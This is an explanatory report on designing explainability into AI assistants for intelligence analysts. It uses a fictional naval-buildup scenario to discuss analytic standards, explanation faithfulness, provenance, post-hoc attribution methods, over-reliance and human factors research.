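# Designing explainability into AI assistants for intelligence analysts

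## What intelligence analysts do and what an AI assistant could explain to them

Intelligence analysts turn information about foreign states, groups and people into judgements that officials can act on. The information comes from satellites, intercepted communications, human sources and public material. Much of it is incomplete, and an adversary may have planted some of it. An AI assistant for this work is software that retrieves, sorts, summarises, drafts or recommends, while the analyst remains responsible for the judgement. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies research review with military users in mind, defines explainability as a system's ability to provide "satisfactory, accurate, and efficient explanations" of its results.

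Agencies are now building such assistants into analysts' tools. The CIA plans to have AI "co-workers" in all its analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, wants AI to help its analysts search large stores of data, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026).

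An analyst who uses an AI assistant is responsible for the work the assistant does. Whether designers should therefore build the assistant from the start to show how it reaches its outputs depends on what analysts must show their own readers and what people do with explanations.

### An invented question, from tasking to report

In *AI and expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes decision-makers as delegating both observation and interpretation to an intelligence service that can look where they cannot.

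Suppose six landing ships from Taveria, a fictional state, gather in its southern port of Dorrin. Sorn, an island that Taveria claims but a neighbour governs, lies across the strait. An American defence official must decide by Friday whether to move two warships towards the strait, and asks the analyst who covers Taveria whether it is preparing to seize Sorn within the next 60 days.

*Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), guidance from the British defence ministry's science laboratory, Dstl, distinguishes puzzles from mysteries. A puzzle has a definite answer that new information can supply, such as how many ships are in Dorrin today. A mystery depends on human behaviour, and the analyst may know only which events to look for. The Sorn question is mostly a mystery, because Taveria's leaders may not have decided yet.

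The analyst begins with triage, which means weighing new reports against what the office already knows. SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), the product of workshops that the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, ran with an Australian institute, gives the later steps as research, planning the report, drafting, checks on method and contact with the reader. By Tuesday evening the file on Sorn holds five items:

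- Satellite images show six landing ships on the 3rd of the month and four on the 12th. Cloud hid the port on the eight days between.
- Taveria's defence ministry has announced an exercise.
- A human source has heard that marine officers have lost their leave.
- A regional newspaper carries the same story about leave.
- Customs records show a large purchase of field-hospital supplies.

The gap in the images matters because two ships left and nobody saw where they went. The analyst also has to consider deception, since a government would announce an exercise whether it planned to hold one or wanted cover for an attack. The ships themselves could have been positioned to mislead anyone watching by satellite.

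So the analyst sets out competing hypotheses: Taveria means to take the island, it is holding an exercise, or it wants to frighten its neighbour during fishing talks. Analysis of competing hypotheses, a technique that SCSP describes, tests them side by side to see which has the most consistent evidence. Six ships in port fit all three hypotheses, so they don't help the analyst choose between them. The hospital supplies help a little, because a show of force hardly needs them, though a large exercise might.

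The analyst drafts a judgement that a seizure is unlikely. Economists check the customs records, naval specialists ask about the missing ships, and editors review the text. SCSP notes that the finished report belongs more to the organisation than to its author. On Friday the official reads one page and decides not to move the warships.

Very little of the week's reasoning reaches that official. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, an essay on how AI might change analytic work, argues that the finished document usually leaves out the alternatives an analyst considered and the source biases they weighed. An AI assistant adds another layer of unseen reasoning between the analyst and the raw reporting.

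### What the analyst has to show

Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets out how much of this reasoning American analysts must show in a report. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issued the directive as *Analytic Standards* (2015). Later technical amendments cover annual training and the office that hears analysts' complaints. The directive is still in everyday use. According to ExecutiveGov's *DIA Issues 'Will to Fight' Analytic Guidance*, new Defense Intelligence Agency guidance on judging an opponent's will to fight directs analysts to follow it.

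The directive sets five analytic standards. Analysis must be objective, which requires analysts to be aware of their own assumptions and consider contrary information. It must be independent of political considerations, so the official's known wish to keep the warships at home must not influence the Sorn judgement. It must be timely, because even a perfect report is no use if it arrives on Saturday. It must draw on all available sources and identify critical gaps. Finally, it must meet nine tradecraft standards, which contain most of the detail.

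| Tradecraft standard | What the analyst has to show | In the Sorn report |
|---|---|---|
| Sources, data and methods | Where the information came from and what affects its quality, including access, age, bias and possible deception | The human source heard about the cancelled leave second-hand; the ministry has a motive to mislead |
| Uncertainty | How likely the event is, how confident the analyst is in the basis for saying so, and what causes the doubt | Eight days without images; no reporting from inside the leadership |
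| Information versus judgement | Which statements convey intelligence, which are assumptions or conclusions, and what follows if an assumption fails | "Four ships were in port on the 12th" is information; "the other two went for repair" is an assumption |
| Alternatives | Plausible rival hypotheses and the signs that would favour them | Ammunition loading would favour a seizure |
| Relevance to the customer | What the matter means for the reader's decision | How many hours of warning the official would have if the ships sailed |
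| Argument | A main message up front, with its support and the significant evidence against it | "Unlikely" comes first; the hospital supplies appear as contrary evidence |
| Change or consistency | Whether the judgement differs from earlier ones, and why | Last month's report had "very unlikely" |
| Accuracy | A clear judgement on likelihood, timing and nature, even at the risk of being wrong | "Unlikely within 60 days", not "a seizure remains possible" |
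| Visual information | A map, chart or image where it conveys the point better than text | A timeline of ship counts with the cloudy days left blank |

*Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, criticizes the order because relevance to the decision-maker comes only fifth of nine, on the sixth page of eight.

The directive is unusually exact about uncertainty, assigning fixed terms to seven probability ranges: "almost no chance" means 1 to 5 per cent, "very unlikely" 5 to 20, "unlikely" 20 to 45, "roughly even chance" 45 to 55, "likely" 55 to 80, "very likely" 80 to 95 and "almost certain" 95 to 99. It also lists synonyms, such as "remote" and "highly improbable", for the same ranges.

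Confidence refers to the logic and evidence behind a judgement, not to the likelihood of the event. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The Sorn analyst therefore writes that Taveria is unlikely to try to seize the island within 60 days, and then, in a new sentence, that confidence in this judgement is low because of the missing images.

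The directive requires analysts to identify the sources and methodologies on which their judgements rest. It doesn't mention artificial intelligence, but if an assistant's search found the evidence, that search is arguably part of the methodology. SCSP similarly holds that the output of language models must meet Directive 203 and its companion on sourcing, Directive 206. Researchers have also turned the tradecraft standards into a scorecard for AI systems, which this report discusses below with the assistant called READIT.

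### Four things an assistant could explain

Suppose an assistant assembled the Sorn file. On Monday the analyst asked it for reporting on landing ships at Dorrin. It returned the five items, a one-line summary ("activity consistent with preparation for an amphibious landing") and a score of 0.82.

At a minimum, the analyst needs to know which items, and which passages in them, support the summary. This helps meet the standard on sources, but a list of documents alone does not. Dstl advises its readers to ask where data came from and why someone produced it. The ministry published its announcement for foreigners to read, whereas a clerk filled in the customs record because the job required it. If an assistant presents both as equal "sources", it leaves out this difference in purpose, which is what the analyst most needs to weigh.

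The assistant could explain how it found its information. If its search covered only the last 30 days by default, it would miss an old report that six landing ships gathered in Dorrin last autumn, trained for three weeks and went home. All five items on the screen would be genuine and the summary would be a fair reading of them, but the analyst would lack the document that most favours the exercise hypothesis. A line stating the search terms, databases and dates would be enough to prompt a second search.

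The assistant could explain **what its confidence score of 0.82 measures**. The National Academies, following a model by Endsley and Jones, separate four levels of uncertainty, and the score could refer to any of them: the data (is the source reliable, are images missing?), the system's interpretation of the data (are those hulls really landing ships?), the projection of future events (will they sail for Sorn?) and the decision (would two warships deter Taveria or provoke it?). If 0.82 is an image classifier's score for recognising a type of ship, it has no bearing on what Taveria intends. An analyst who mistook it for the chance of a landing would see that 82 per cent falls in the directive's band for "very likely" and tell the official that a landing was very likely. That would be a serious error, even though the wording complied with the directive.

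**What the assistant left out** is the hardest of the four to explain, because nothing on the screen shows that a document is missing. An assistant can list the reports it retrieved and then dropped, and it can state what its index covers, but it cannot list reports that were never in the index. Practitioners in SCSP's workshops also worried that software that screens out everything except the most relevant reports takes away the tangential reading through which analysts become experts. The Sorn analyst might have remembered last year's exercise from such reading.

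Not every task needs this much explanation. When an analyst wants ideas, such as ten reasons why Taveria might call off a landing, SCSP suggests that the answers need to be plausible more than explainable. The analyst will test each idea anyway. Explainability matters more for a summary that goes into the report unchanged.

### Transparency, explanation, faithfulness and provenance

Transparency is the user's ability both to explain a system's results and to inspect its goals and constraints. The Sorn analyst has it if she can explain why these five reports came up and can also see that the system ranks reports from a 30-day window by their similarity to the query. Process transparency is the part that covers what the system did to get a result, such as which search it ran and within what limits.

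Writers in the field divide the concept differently. The National Academies distinguish display transparency, a real-time understanding of what the system is doing, from explainability, which gives the reasons for an action or recommendation after the fact. Their committee expected that when users are under severe time pressure, explanations would mostly help on later occasions, by improving users' mental model of how the system behaves. Explanations can affect the current decision when the user has time to read them. A pilot usually lacks that time and an analyst with a Friday deadline usually has it, which is some reason not to apply findings from cockpits directly to intelligence work.

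An explanation is information given to a user about why a system produced a particular output. An example is "This report ranks first because it mentions Dorrin and landing ships." SCSP would class this as a local explanation, whereas a global explanation describes how the system works in general.

Some systems can explain an output by showing the steps that produced it. MYCIN, an early medical expert system that the National Academies cite, applied explicit rules and could print the chain of rules it had followed. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate step after the output, for a system not designed to give one. Suppose the Sorn assistant ranks reports with a neural network, and a language model then receives the top report and explains its relevance by writing, "It describes medical preparations typical of an assault." This explanation is sensible but may have nothing to do with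 the ranking, which perhaps favoured that report because it was the newest.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the process that produced the output. One can test for it, at least roughly. Suppose an assistant says it ranked a report first because of a passage about medical supplies. If one deletes the passage, runs the ranking again and the report stays first, the passage was not what put it there. If changing the report's date makes it drop, the date was the real reason. An analyst who sees only the explanation cannot run either test, and a well-written explanation gives no hint that it is unfaithful. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that coherent explanations and confident language can mimic human reasoning, and that analysts may give them too much weight. The article does not measure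 how often this happens.

Provenance is the record of which sources and processing steps a piece of information came from. In the Sorn file, the human source and the newspaper appear to confirm each other on the cancelled leave. Their provenance might show that both got the story from the same marine officer's brother, and that a machine translated the newspaper's version. The two reports would then count as only one, possibly with a translation error. An explanation can include accurate provenance and still be unfaithful, because an assistant may record every source correctly but give a false reason for ranking them as it did.

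When a system cannot explain itself faithfully, SCSP proposes treating it like a human source, by judging it on past performance, spot-checking it and looking for corroboration. This seems workable for counting ships, where someone can check the count, but a track record for judging intentions would be sparse and slow to build.

### Trust, reliance and a worked example

Trust is a user's attitude that a system will help in an uncertain situation. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is whether the user accepts, changes or rejects an output. Trust and reliance often occur together, but not always. The Sorn analyst may distrust the assistant and still paste in its summary at five o'clock on Friday because checking it would take two hours.

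Explanations can raise trust for good or bad reasons. The National Academies use a model by Lee and See in which trust has three bases. Affective trust depends on whether the system feels safe and rewarding to deal with. Analogic trust comes from familiar patterns, so an assistant that writes in the house style of an intelligence report gains trust regardless of the content. Only analytic trust depends on understanding the reasoning behind the conclusion, and it takes the most time.

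Dstl's guidance argues for openness because analysts trust a system less if it is not transparent about how it got its answer, and that distrust slows everything down. The National Academies report that explanations increased trust in several studies, at the risk of over-reliance, even when they gave the user no meaningful new information.

Over-reliance is the share of wrong outputs that the user accepts. Under-reliance is the share of right outputs that the user rejects. Both need to be calculated because a single acceptance rate doesn't show whether the accepted outputs were right or wrong. In a hypothetical example, an assistant is right in 80 of 100 cases, and an analyst works through all of them, once without explanations and once with.

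| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 80 | 76 | 78 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | 12 | 16 |
| All answers accepted, of 100 | 88 | 94 |
| Under-reliance | 4 of 80 = 5% | 2 of 80 = 2.5% |
| Over-reliance | 12 of 20 = 60% | 16 of 20 = 80% |
| Correct decisions | 76 + 8 = 84 | 78 + 4 = 82 |

The last row assumes that the analyst corrects every wrong answer she rejects and makes an error whenever she rejects a right one. Explanations then lead her to accept two more right answers, which adds two correct decisions, and four more wrong ones, which removes four. The number of answers she accepts rises from 88 to 94 while her correct decisions fall from 84 to 82, a change that might well appear as an improvement on a trust questionnaire.

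If she corrects only half of the wrong answers she rejects, the totals become 76 + 4 without explanations and 78 + 2 with them, or 80 in both cases. If she corrects fewer than half, the explanations leave her slightly better off, because she gains little from rejecting wrong answers that she can't correct. The harm from over-reliance therefore depends on how good the analyst is without the assistant, which acceptance figures don't measure. The totals also count every error equally, but the defence official would consider missing a seizure of Sorn far worse than sending two warships for nothing.

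Explanations do not always work this way. The National Academies describe a 2016 experiment by Mercado and colleagues that measured correct acceptance and correct rejection separately, though it tested an automated agent rather than an analyst's assistant. Showing the agent's reasoning raised correct acceptance by 11 per cent and correct rejection by 12 per cent. Showing its uncertainty as well raised correct acceptance by a further 2 per cent and correct rejection by a further 14 per cent. In that setting, the extra information helped people most in spotting bad answers.

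Filling in such a table requires knowing which answers were right. Experimenters can choose questions with known answers, but Dstl points out that in live intelligence work people rarely learn what would have happened if they had done something else. If the official had moved the warships and no landing had followed, nobody could have said whether Taveria had backed down or had only ever planned an exercise.

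## The argument for building transparency in from the start

Designers can add transparency to an AI assistant once it works, or they can require it from the first sketch. The argument for starting early has four premises:

1. Analysts must justify their judgements to other people.
2. When an assistant has contributed to a judgement, analysts can justify it only if they know what the assistant did.
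3. Some of that information disappears unless the assistant records it while it works.
4. Early choices of model, data structure and interface determine what the assistant can record.

If all four claims are true, designers should decide what an assistant must record and show before they decide how to build it. Whether to keep the link between a sentence in a summary and its source report is a small design choice, but it is enough to test the claims.

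### Keeping or discarding a link

Suppose the assistant used the human source's report to write "Marine officers have lost their leave" in the Sorn file's summary. The designers can have the software store a link between that sentence and the report, or let it discard the link once the text is on the screen.

Analysts' duty to justify their judgements is hardly in dispute. American analysts are bound by Directive 203. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) traces the British equivalent to the Butler Review of 2004, which found that key assessments before the Iraq war did not properly reflect the limits of the underlying intelligence. British standards now require analysis to have eight qualities, including being "auditable". To check where the sentence about leave came from, an auditor would need the link to its source.

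Whether the analyst needs to know what the assistant did depends on what she can check herself. If she opens the human source's report, reads it and cites it, how the assistant found it matters no more than which colleague might have mentioned it. The premise is therefore too strong for a single document, but it holds when there is no document to open. She can vouch for the summary's statement that no reporting mentions ammunition loading only if she knows the limits of the search. The same is true of a summary of 4,000 reports that nobody has time to read.

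If the designers discard the link between a statement and its source, other software can still look for a matching report later. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared language models that cite while they write with systems that add citations to a finished draft. They found a consistent trade-off between coverage, roughly how much of the text gets a citation, and the correctness of the citations. In both approaches, quality depended mainly on how well the system retrieved documents. *C²-Cite* (2026), which proposes a method for citing during writing, describes another way to recover sources afterwards, by analysing signals inside the model, but this takes extra computing because it adds a second stage.

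Citations can still be added after the link to a source has been discarded, but a later match finds a report that supports the sentence, which may not be the report the assistant used. The regional newspaper has the same story about leave, perhaps in wording closer to the assistant's. If the matching software picks the newspaper, the analyst will think the claim came from a public source and won't see that it came from someone who heard it second-hand. Matching also can't recover which reports the assistant ranked and then dropped, what its index contained on Monday, or which version of the model was running. A citation that a language model writes as it drafts doesn't provide this information either, because it is part of the generated text. Only a separate log can establish which passages the model received.

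Early choices constrain what the assistant can record. To link a summary to its sources, the index has to store each passage with its report number and position, the drafting software has to pass these along, and the interface has to let analysts open the passages. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2022), in *Explainable software systems*, treat explainability as a non-functional requirement, meaning a quality of the whole system, like security or speed. Engineers can rebuild an index that lacks report numbers so that later summaries have links, but the older summaries will remain untraceable.

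That leaves a narrower argument, which seems to me sound... 

namely that designers should record from the start whatever nobody can reconstruct later and analysts cannot check for themselves.

### How post-hoc methods work and where they mislead

A team that has already built an opaque system can try to explain it from outside. Feature attribution gives each part of an input a number for its contribution to one output. Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME), a widely used version, runs the system on altered copies of the input, such as copies with words deleted. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the system's scores, counting the copies nearest the original most heavily. SHAP, another common method, adds the features in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the score.

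Suppose a ranker gives a report 0.9 if it contains both "Dorrin" and "landing", and 0.2 if either word is missing. The score doesn't change when SHAP adds "Dorrin" first, but rises by 0.7 when it adds "Dorrin" second. SHAP averages the two changes and assigns 0.35 to "Dorrin", and the same calculation gives 0.35 for "landing". A LIME-style fit gives the same values if it equally weights the four versions of the report made by keeping or removing each word.

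The arithmetic is right, but an analyst would naturally conclude that a report with "Dorrin" alone scores 0.2 + 0.35 = 0.55, when it scores only 0.2. She would have no reason to suspect that a report on "amphibious vessels at Dorrin" was at the bottom of the list.

Saliency maps do something similar for images. One common kind calculates how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly, and colours the pixels that affect it most. If the map for a landing ship highlights the area around the bow, the analyst may assume that the classifier recognised the bow ramp. But the classifier might have learned to recognise the quay behind the bow, because most of its training photographs came from Dorrin, and it would then miss the same ship elsewhere. *A Human-Centred Process Model for Explainable AI* (Baber, McCormick and Apperly, 2022) cautions that a saliency map may not even show features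 that the system used.

People can also make errors when they interpret an explanation. The Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats (CREST), which the British security and intelligence agencies partly fund, says LIME's short lists have an advantage because working memory holds only about five to nine features. It also warns that people can rationalise almost any combination of features, especially one that fits a story they already favour. An analyst who expects an exercise, for example, can read the list as evidence of one. CREST recommends letting analysts ask what-if questions, such as what the score would be without a given feature. One such question would expose the problem in the Dorrin example.

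### Matching the explanation to the technique

*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018) offers a way to specify the explanation before choosing the technique. It classifies explanations by Source (where the information comes from), Depth (how far back the explanation goes) and Scope (whether it concerns particular decisions or the system's behaviour more widely).

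| Dimension | Kind of explanation | Example from the Sorn file | What can supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Post-hoc rationalisation | A separate program infers why a report ranked first | LIME and similar methods |
| Source | Introspective | The ranker prints the rule it applied | Rules, decision trees |
| Depth | Attribute identity | "Dorrin" and "landing" mattered | Attribution scores, saliency maps |
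| Depth | Attribute use | Both words had to appear | Rules, decision trees |
| Depth | Model | The ranker learned the rule from searches made in a year without exercises | Records kept from training |
| Scope | Justification | Why this report ranked first | Most current methods |
| Scope | Teaching | Which other reports the ranker treats alike, and what would change their rank | Similar cases, tests of the decision boundary |

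Explanations fall on a continuum according to how much they draw on a system's internal workings. At the introspective extreme, a program could print every number in its memory, which would be accurate but useless. Some methods for explaining neural networks fall in the middle because they use information from inside the network.

The kind of explanation an application needs depends on how people will use it. Sheh and Monteath think a plausible post-hoc explanation may be enough when a service robot takes an odd route. For accident investigation or legal compliance, they want introspective explanations at Model depth. (Their discussion of this case swaps the terms Depth and Scope, but their definitions make the meaning clear.) If an image system mistakes a turtle for a weapon, a saliency map shows which pixels mattered, while a Model explanation may suggest where else the system will make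 the same mistake.

An intelligence assistant has to serve both daily use and a later inquiry. For the question "Why did this report rank first?", the Sorn analyst needs an introspective explanation of how the ranker used the words. A designer who writes down this requirement first will see that a neural ranker with LIME attached does not meet it. *A Systematic Method to Understand Requirements for Explainable AI (XAI) Systems* (2019) proposes the same order of work in an industrial case, first establishing what people need explained and then assessing what existing techniques can do.

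Decision trees, which classify by a series of if-then tests, can in principle supply every combination of Source, Depth and Scope, but Sheh and Monteath warn against relying on that. A tree tests one quantity at a time, so it breaks a simple boundary such as y = x into many rules. Suppose an alert should sound whenever today's count of landing ships exceeds the count on the same date last year, and both counts run from 0 to 9. The tree needs at least 18 tests to be always right, and an analyst who read them all might not notice that they compare the two counts. If the designers store the difference between the counts, the tree needs only one test, so the choice of data matters more to the explanation here than the choice of model.

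Sheh and Monteath, writing in 2018, do not discuss language models. Their categories still help in writing a specification but leave open how to classify the reasons a language model gives for its own answer.

### Objections and replies

Explainability may reduce accuracy. Sheh and Monteath say that it often reduces performance or takes more development effort, though they give no figures. The effect depends on the design. Replacing a neural ranker with a few rules could well lose relevant reports, but storing the list of passages the ranker returned doesn't affect its ranking. Designers can also confine opaque components to early stages of the work. Participants in the research by Hughes and colleagues saw some value in this, but expected interpretable reporting to corroborate the output before it informed a high-stakes decision.

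More explanation also means more to read, and the Sorn analyst has a Friday deadline. But designers can decide separately what the assistant records and what it displays. It could log 400 dropped reports and show only one line, "400 reports below the cut-off", which the analyst can open to see the list. This reduces clutter, but a busy analyst may never open it.

Delay can be an argument for building in transparency as well as against it. Hughes and colleagues note that checking AI outputs by hand could use up the time the AI had saved. Storing a link from each sentence to its source passage makes checking faster. Suppose a summary has 40 sentences, and the analyst takes one minute to open a linked passage but five to find it herself. A full check then takes 40 minutes with links and 200 without. These figures are invented and leave out the engineers' time, which could be considerable on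 an old system.

A harder objection to answer is that some needs emerge only in use. *UKAuthority's Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence* reports an earlier study's advice that people who introduce such tools must understand analysts' real working environments, because analysts handle the output in highly specific ways. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) describes explainability as an interactive process in which users interpret what they see through their background knowledge. If so, no specification written before people use the tool can be complete. This is a good reason to keep the display easy to change, but a weaker objection to early recording, because people can use a log of searches and dropped reports to answer questions that nobody had thought of when the software was written. However, a log cannot contain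 distinctions missing from the data, such as whether a source saw something or heard about it, so designers still have to study the work before they build.

Some sources are too secret to show the analyst. The assistant could instead describe the source's access and reliability, and keep the full record for a reviewer with the right clearance. This works better if each passage is labelled with its classification from the start. Even then, a phrase like "three further reports support this" could reveal that an agency has a source in Taveria's navy. A complete record of which secrets support which judgements would also be valuable to a foreign spy. In some cases the analyst will have to accept a partial explanation.

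Finally, it is reasonable to prefer a well-tested system to a well-explained one for a task like counting ships, but a system that performs well can later fail. *Asking Why in AI* gives the example of Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu from web searches and at first performed extremely well against official statistics. After it failed, Lazer and colleagues identified lack of transparency as the key issue in a 2014 analysis. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which machine-learning models degraded over time in 91 per cent of cases. Adversaries who learn what an assistant looks for can also change their behaviour in ways that past tests would not cover. Testing is still needed to show how often the assistant is wrong, because an assistant can give a faithful account of a bad search, but an explanation may help the analyst judge whether a particular answer is wrong.

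### Explanation as agreement

*Understanding The Problem Of Explanation When Using Artificial Intelligence In Intelligence Analysis*, a report for CREST by Baber, McCormick and Apperly (2021), defines explanation as the process by which two parties establish and maintain common ground, according to CREST's summary. The parties must agree on which features of a situation to attend to and why those features are relevant. The argument so far has instead treated an explanation as something the assistant holds and hands over.

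The framework has three levels of relevance. A cluster is a group of features that tend to occur together, such as landing ships, cancelled leave and hospital supplies. A belief gives a reason for the cluster, for example that Taveria is preparing an assault. A policy justifies the belief and relates it to action, such as moving two warships. An assistant may find a cluster but offer nothing to support the belief, and an analyst can easily fill in the missing step without noticing.

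The 2022 paper by Baber and colleagues illustrates this with a training exercise for intelligence analysts. The evidence mentions boxes that travel by yacht and van, and describes their contents variously as machine parts, electricals and white powder. To connect these items, two analysts first need some shared knowledge of the geography, including that the warehouse is in Leeds and that a road links Leeds to the port of Exmouth. One analyst may then believe that all the boxes hold white powder and that the other labels are deliberately misleading, but pointing to the word "boxes" will not persuade a colleague who rejects that belief.

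Either party can therefore align with the other or challenge them, over the features or over their relevance:

| | Align | Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Features | The assistant points out the hospital supplies | The analyst asks why it ignored the ministry's announcement |
| Relevance | The assistant links such supplies to past landings | The analyst objects that large exercises need them too, and asks for the score without them |

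Baber and colleagues found that systems at the time mostly supported alignment, and that researchers had paid less attention to challenge. In an article for CREST, Baber argues that explanation is "too complex to be left to the developers of AI systems" and should come from a conversation between user and system about different answers and their consequences.

Designers cannot settle in advance what will explain an output, because that depends on what the analyst already knows. A record of what the assistant did is therefore only raw material for an explanation. But an analyst can challenge the assistant properly only if it can rerun a search with a feature removed or a date changed, and designers have to build that in early. Baber goes too far, at least for intelligence work, when he says that explanation is not an account of how the system produced its answer. An analyst who has to report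 her methods needs that account as well as a conversation with the assistant.

The framework is a proposal, and its examples illustrate it without testing whether it improves analysts' judgements. An earlier experiment by Morar and Baber (2017), described in the 2022 paper, shows how hard it can be to challenge a computer's answers. Participants managed road traffic and compared their own answers with those of a computer that was sometimes wrong. They often missed that the computer was referring to a different motorway ramp or had misread a graph. Baber and colleagues consider the problem worst when a computer is right more than 80 per cent of the time but not always, because users then have to examine each recommendation closely.

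### Telling decision-makers about the limits

The official who reads the Sorn report has even less chance to question the assistant. Hughes and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, studied what such readers need to know about "AI-enriched" intelligence, which is derived wholly or partly with AI. Between June 2023 and January 2024, they held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to outputs from a fictional machine-learning classifier in a scenario about election security.

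The officials examined the AI-enriched intelligence much more closely than they usually examine other sources. All of them were uncomfortable with outputs that nobody could interpret and wanted corroboration. They generally trusted AI more to identify events than to establish causes, so they would use it to start an investigation but not as the sole ground for high-stakes action. Only a minority asked for more technical detail. Those with expertise led the discussion and left others out of parts of it, and one participant "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision".

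This was one exercise with invented outputs, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that people may behave differently when they know researchers are watching. They also expected officials to demand less assurance as AI became familiar. More recent research outside intelligence suggests the opposite danger. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty*, experts who presented AI-based pictures of the future directly to laypeople made it look so certain that their audience saw no need for expert guidance.

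Participants in the Turing study generally agreed that most final reports need little more than a note that AI was used. Too much detail about a tool could lead readers to give it extra weight. Hughes and colleagues recommend a layered approach, with a main text that anyone can follow and technical information available on request. They also call for standard wording for AI-related uncertainty, training for analysts and decision-makers, optional expert briefings before major decisions, and formal accreditation of AI systems.

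Analysts would need far more information about the model than their readers. In the scheme Hughes and colleagues propose, analysts receive several technical measures, such as error rates and the origin of the training data. They summarize these as the model's accuracy and its consistency over time, and then as a single rating of statistical confidence. That rating helps them choose the standard terms for likelihood and confidence in the report.

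The scheme suits a busy official, but each reduction discards information. Suppose the Sorn assistant's ship classifier is right 95 per cent of the time in clear weather and 70 per cent in haze. A single high rating would hide the difference. The analyst can recover it only if the assistant has kept the weather, the error rates and the link to the image.

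## How human factors research finds out what analysts need explained

An engineer who has never worked with satellite images may not know that haze makes ships harder to identify, and may let a classifier discard weather data. Analysts know this so well that they may forget to mention it. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with tools and systems, uncover such knowledge by interviewing analysts about cases they remember, running group exercises and watching people work. Designers can then turn the results into requirements for what an assistant records and shows.

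### Interviews that start from a remembered case

Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview and observation methods for finding out how experts notice, reason and decide in real work. Interviewers avoid opening with "What should the assistant explain?" because analysts usually give a general answer, such as "where it got this". *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, by Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong, describes the work as unpredictable and dependent on expertise, which people find hard to put into words.

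Dstl draws on research into naturalistic decision making, which studies how people decide under pressure outside the laboratory. Experienced firefighters and surgeons recognise a situation as similar to one they have met before and imagine how a course of action would turn out, rather than listing their options and weighing them. An interviewer has to take them back to a particular case to learn what they noticed.

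The critical decision method, which the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed in the 1980s, is a common way to do this. With the Sorn analyst, it might go as follows:

1. The interviewer asks for a case in which her own skill made a difference. She chooses a week two years ago when Taveria moved artillery to a land border, and she judged correctly that the guns had come to train.
2. She tells the story without interruption. The two of them then draw a timeline and mark each point at which she changed her mind or could have decided differently.
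3. At each point, the interviewer asks what she noticed, what she expected next and what else could have explained it. She says that the crews had put up tents and a kitchen in the open, which troops expecting return fire would have hidden.
4. The interviewer changes the facts. Would she have reached the same view if the images had shown only the guns? What would a newcomer have missed?

An engineer would probably have built a classifier to count the guns. But the analyst's judgement depended on the tents, so an assistant that accurately reported "36 guns at the border" would hide what she needed to see. *ELATE v1.2* (2024), a list of design questions from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, describes a real system whose users protested when its designers removed the raw data from the display. They had relied on it to spot what the AI missed, and the developers put it back.

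These interviews take time and skill. Dstl warns that interviewers can affect the answers they get, and recommends training in interviewing and counselling. People who find a very helpful tool boring may also describe working with it inaccurately. If a capability is completely new, interviewees may have no earlier way of doing the task to describe. Cognitive task analysis is still practical with small numbers of experts, and such interviews shaped Pan, a question-answering assistant for analysts.

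### Incidents in which people gained or lost trust

The critical incident technique, which the psychologist John Flanagan published in 1954, collects many short accounts. The researcher asks each participant for one event with a clear outcome, finds out what led to it, and then counts the factors that recur.

Dorton and Harper applied this technique to intelligence work and reported early findings in *Trustable AI*. They recruited people who had planned, collected or analysed intelligence, or had used it to make military decisions. Each participant named an AI technology and recalled an event, or series of events, that made them gain or lose trust in it.

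One account came from an aircraft carrier training off the coast of Virginia. A junior sailor on watch reported a dangerous aerial threat, and the officer in charge almost sent the crew to battle stations before realising that the threat could not be in that area. The software automatically classified every contact as the most dangerous thing it could be, and the sailor didn't know about this setting. The people on watch then needed nearly half the deployment to regain the officer's trust. Displaying "worst case not ruled out" on the screen might have prevented this.

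The full study collected 30 incidents. One participant contributed two and the others one each, which makes 29 people, with careers across the US military and intelligence agencies. The researchers started from about a dozen factors that earlier work had associated with trust, such as usability, reliability and fear of losing one's job, and coded each factor as present or absent in each story. In the nine naval stories that Dorton and Harper reported first, the main counts were:

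| Factor | Trust gained (4 stories) | Trust lost (5 stories) | All 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability, explainability or feedback | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Utility for the task | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Errors or false alarms | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Reputation or endorsement | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Predictability | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, Dorton and Harper (2022) found that explainability and performance were the most prominent factors in the full study. Most incidents involved at least two factors, so it is hard to say how much any one of them mattered.

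The top row of the table includes any understanding of what the AI was doing, why and how, whether the user got it from the system or elsewhere. In one story about lost trust, search and rescue planners could not find errors in a mapping product because they "didn't understand the theory behind what the machine was doing". In a story about gained trust, a signals intelligence collector had learned that a tool was good at alerting him to possible targets but poor at classifying them, and adjusted how he worked. Training could have taught the planners the theory and the collector the tool's weaknesses. The counts are therefore better evidence that analysts need to understand their tools than that every output needs an explanation beside it.

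Nine stories are also too few to compare gains in trust with losses. Errors came up in three of the five stories about lost trust and in none of the four about gained trust. Three stories picked at random from the nine would all fall among the losses about 12 per cent of the time (10 of 84 possible combinations).

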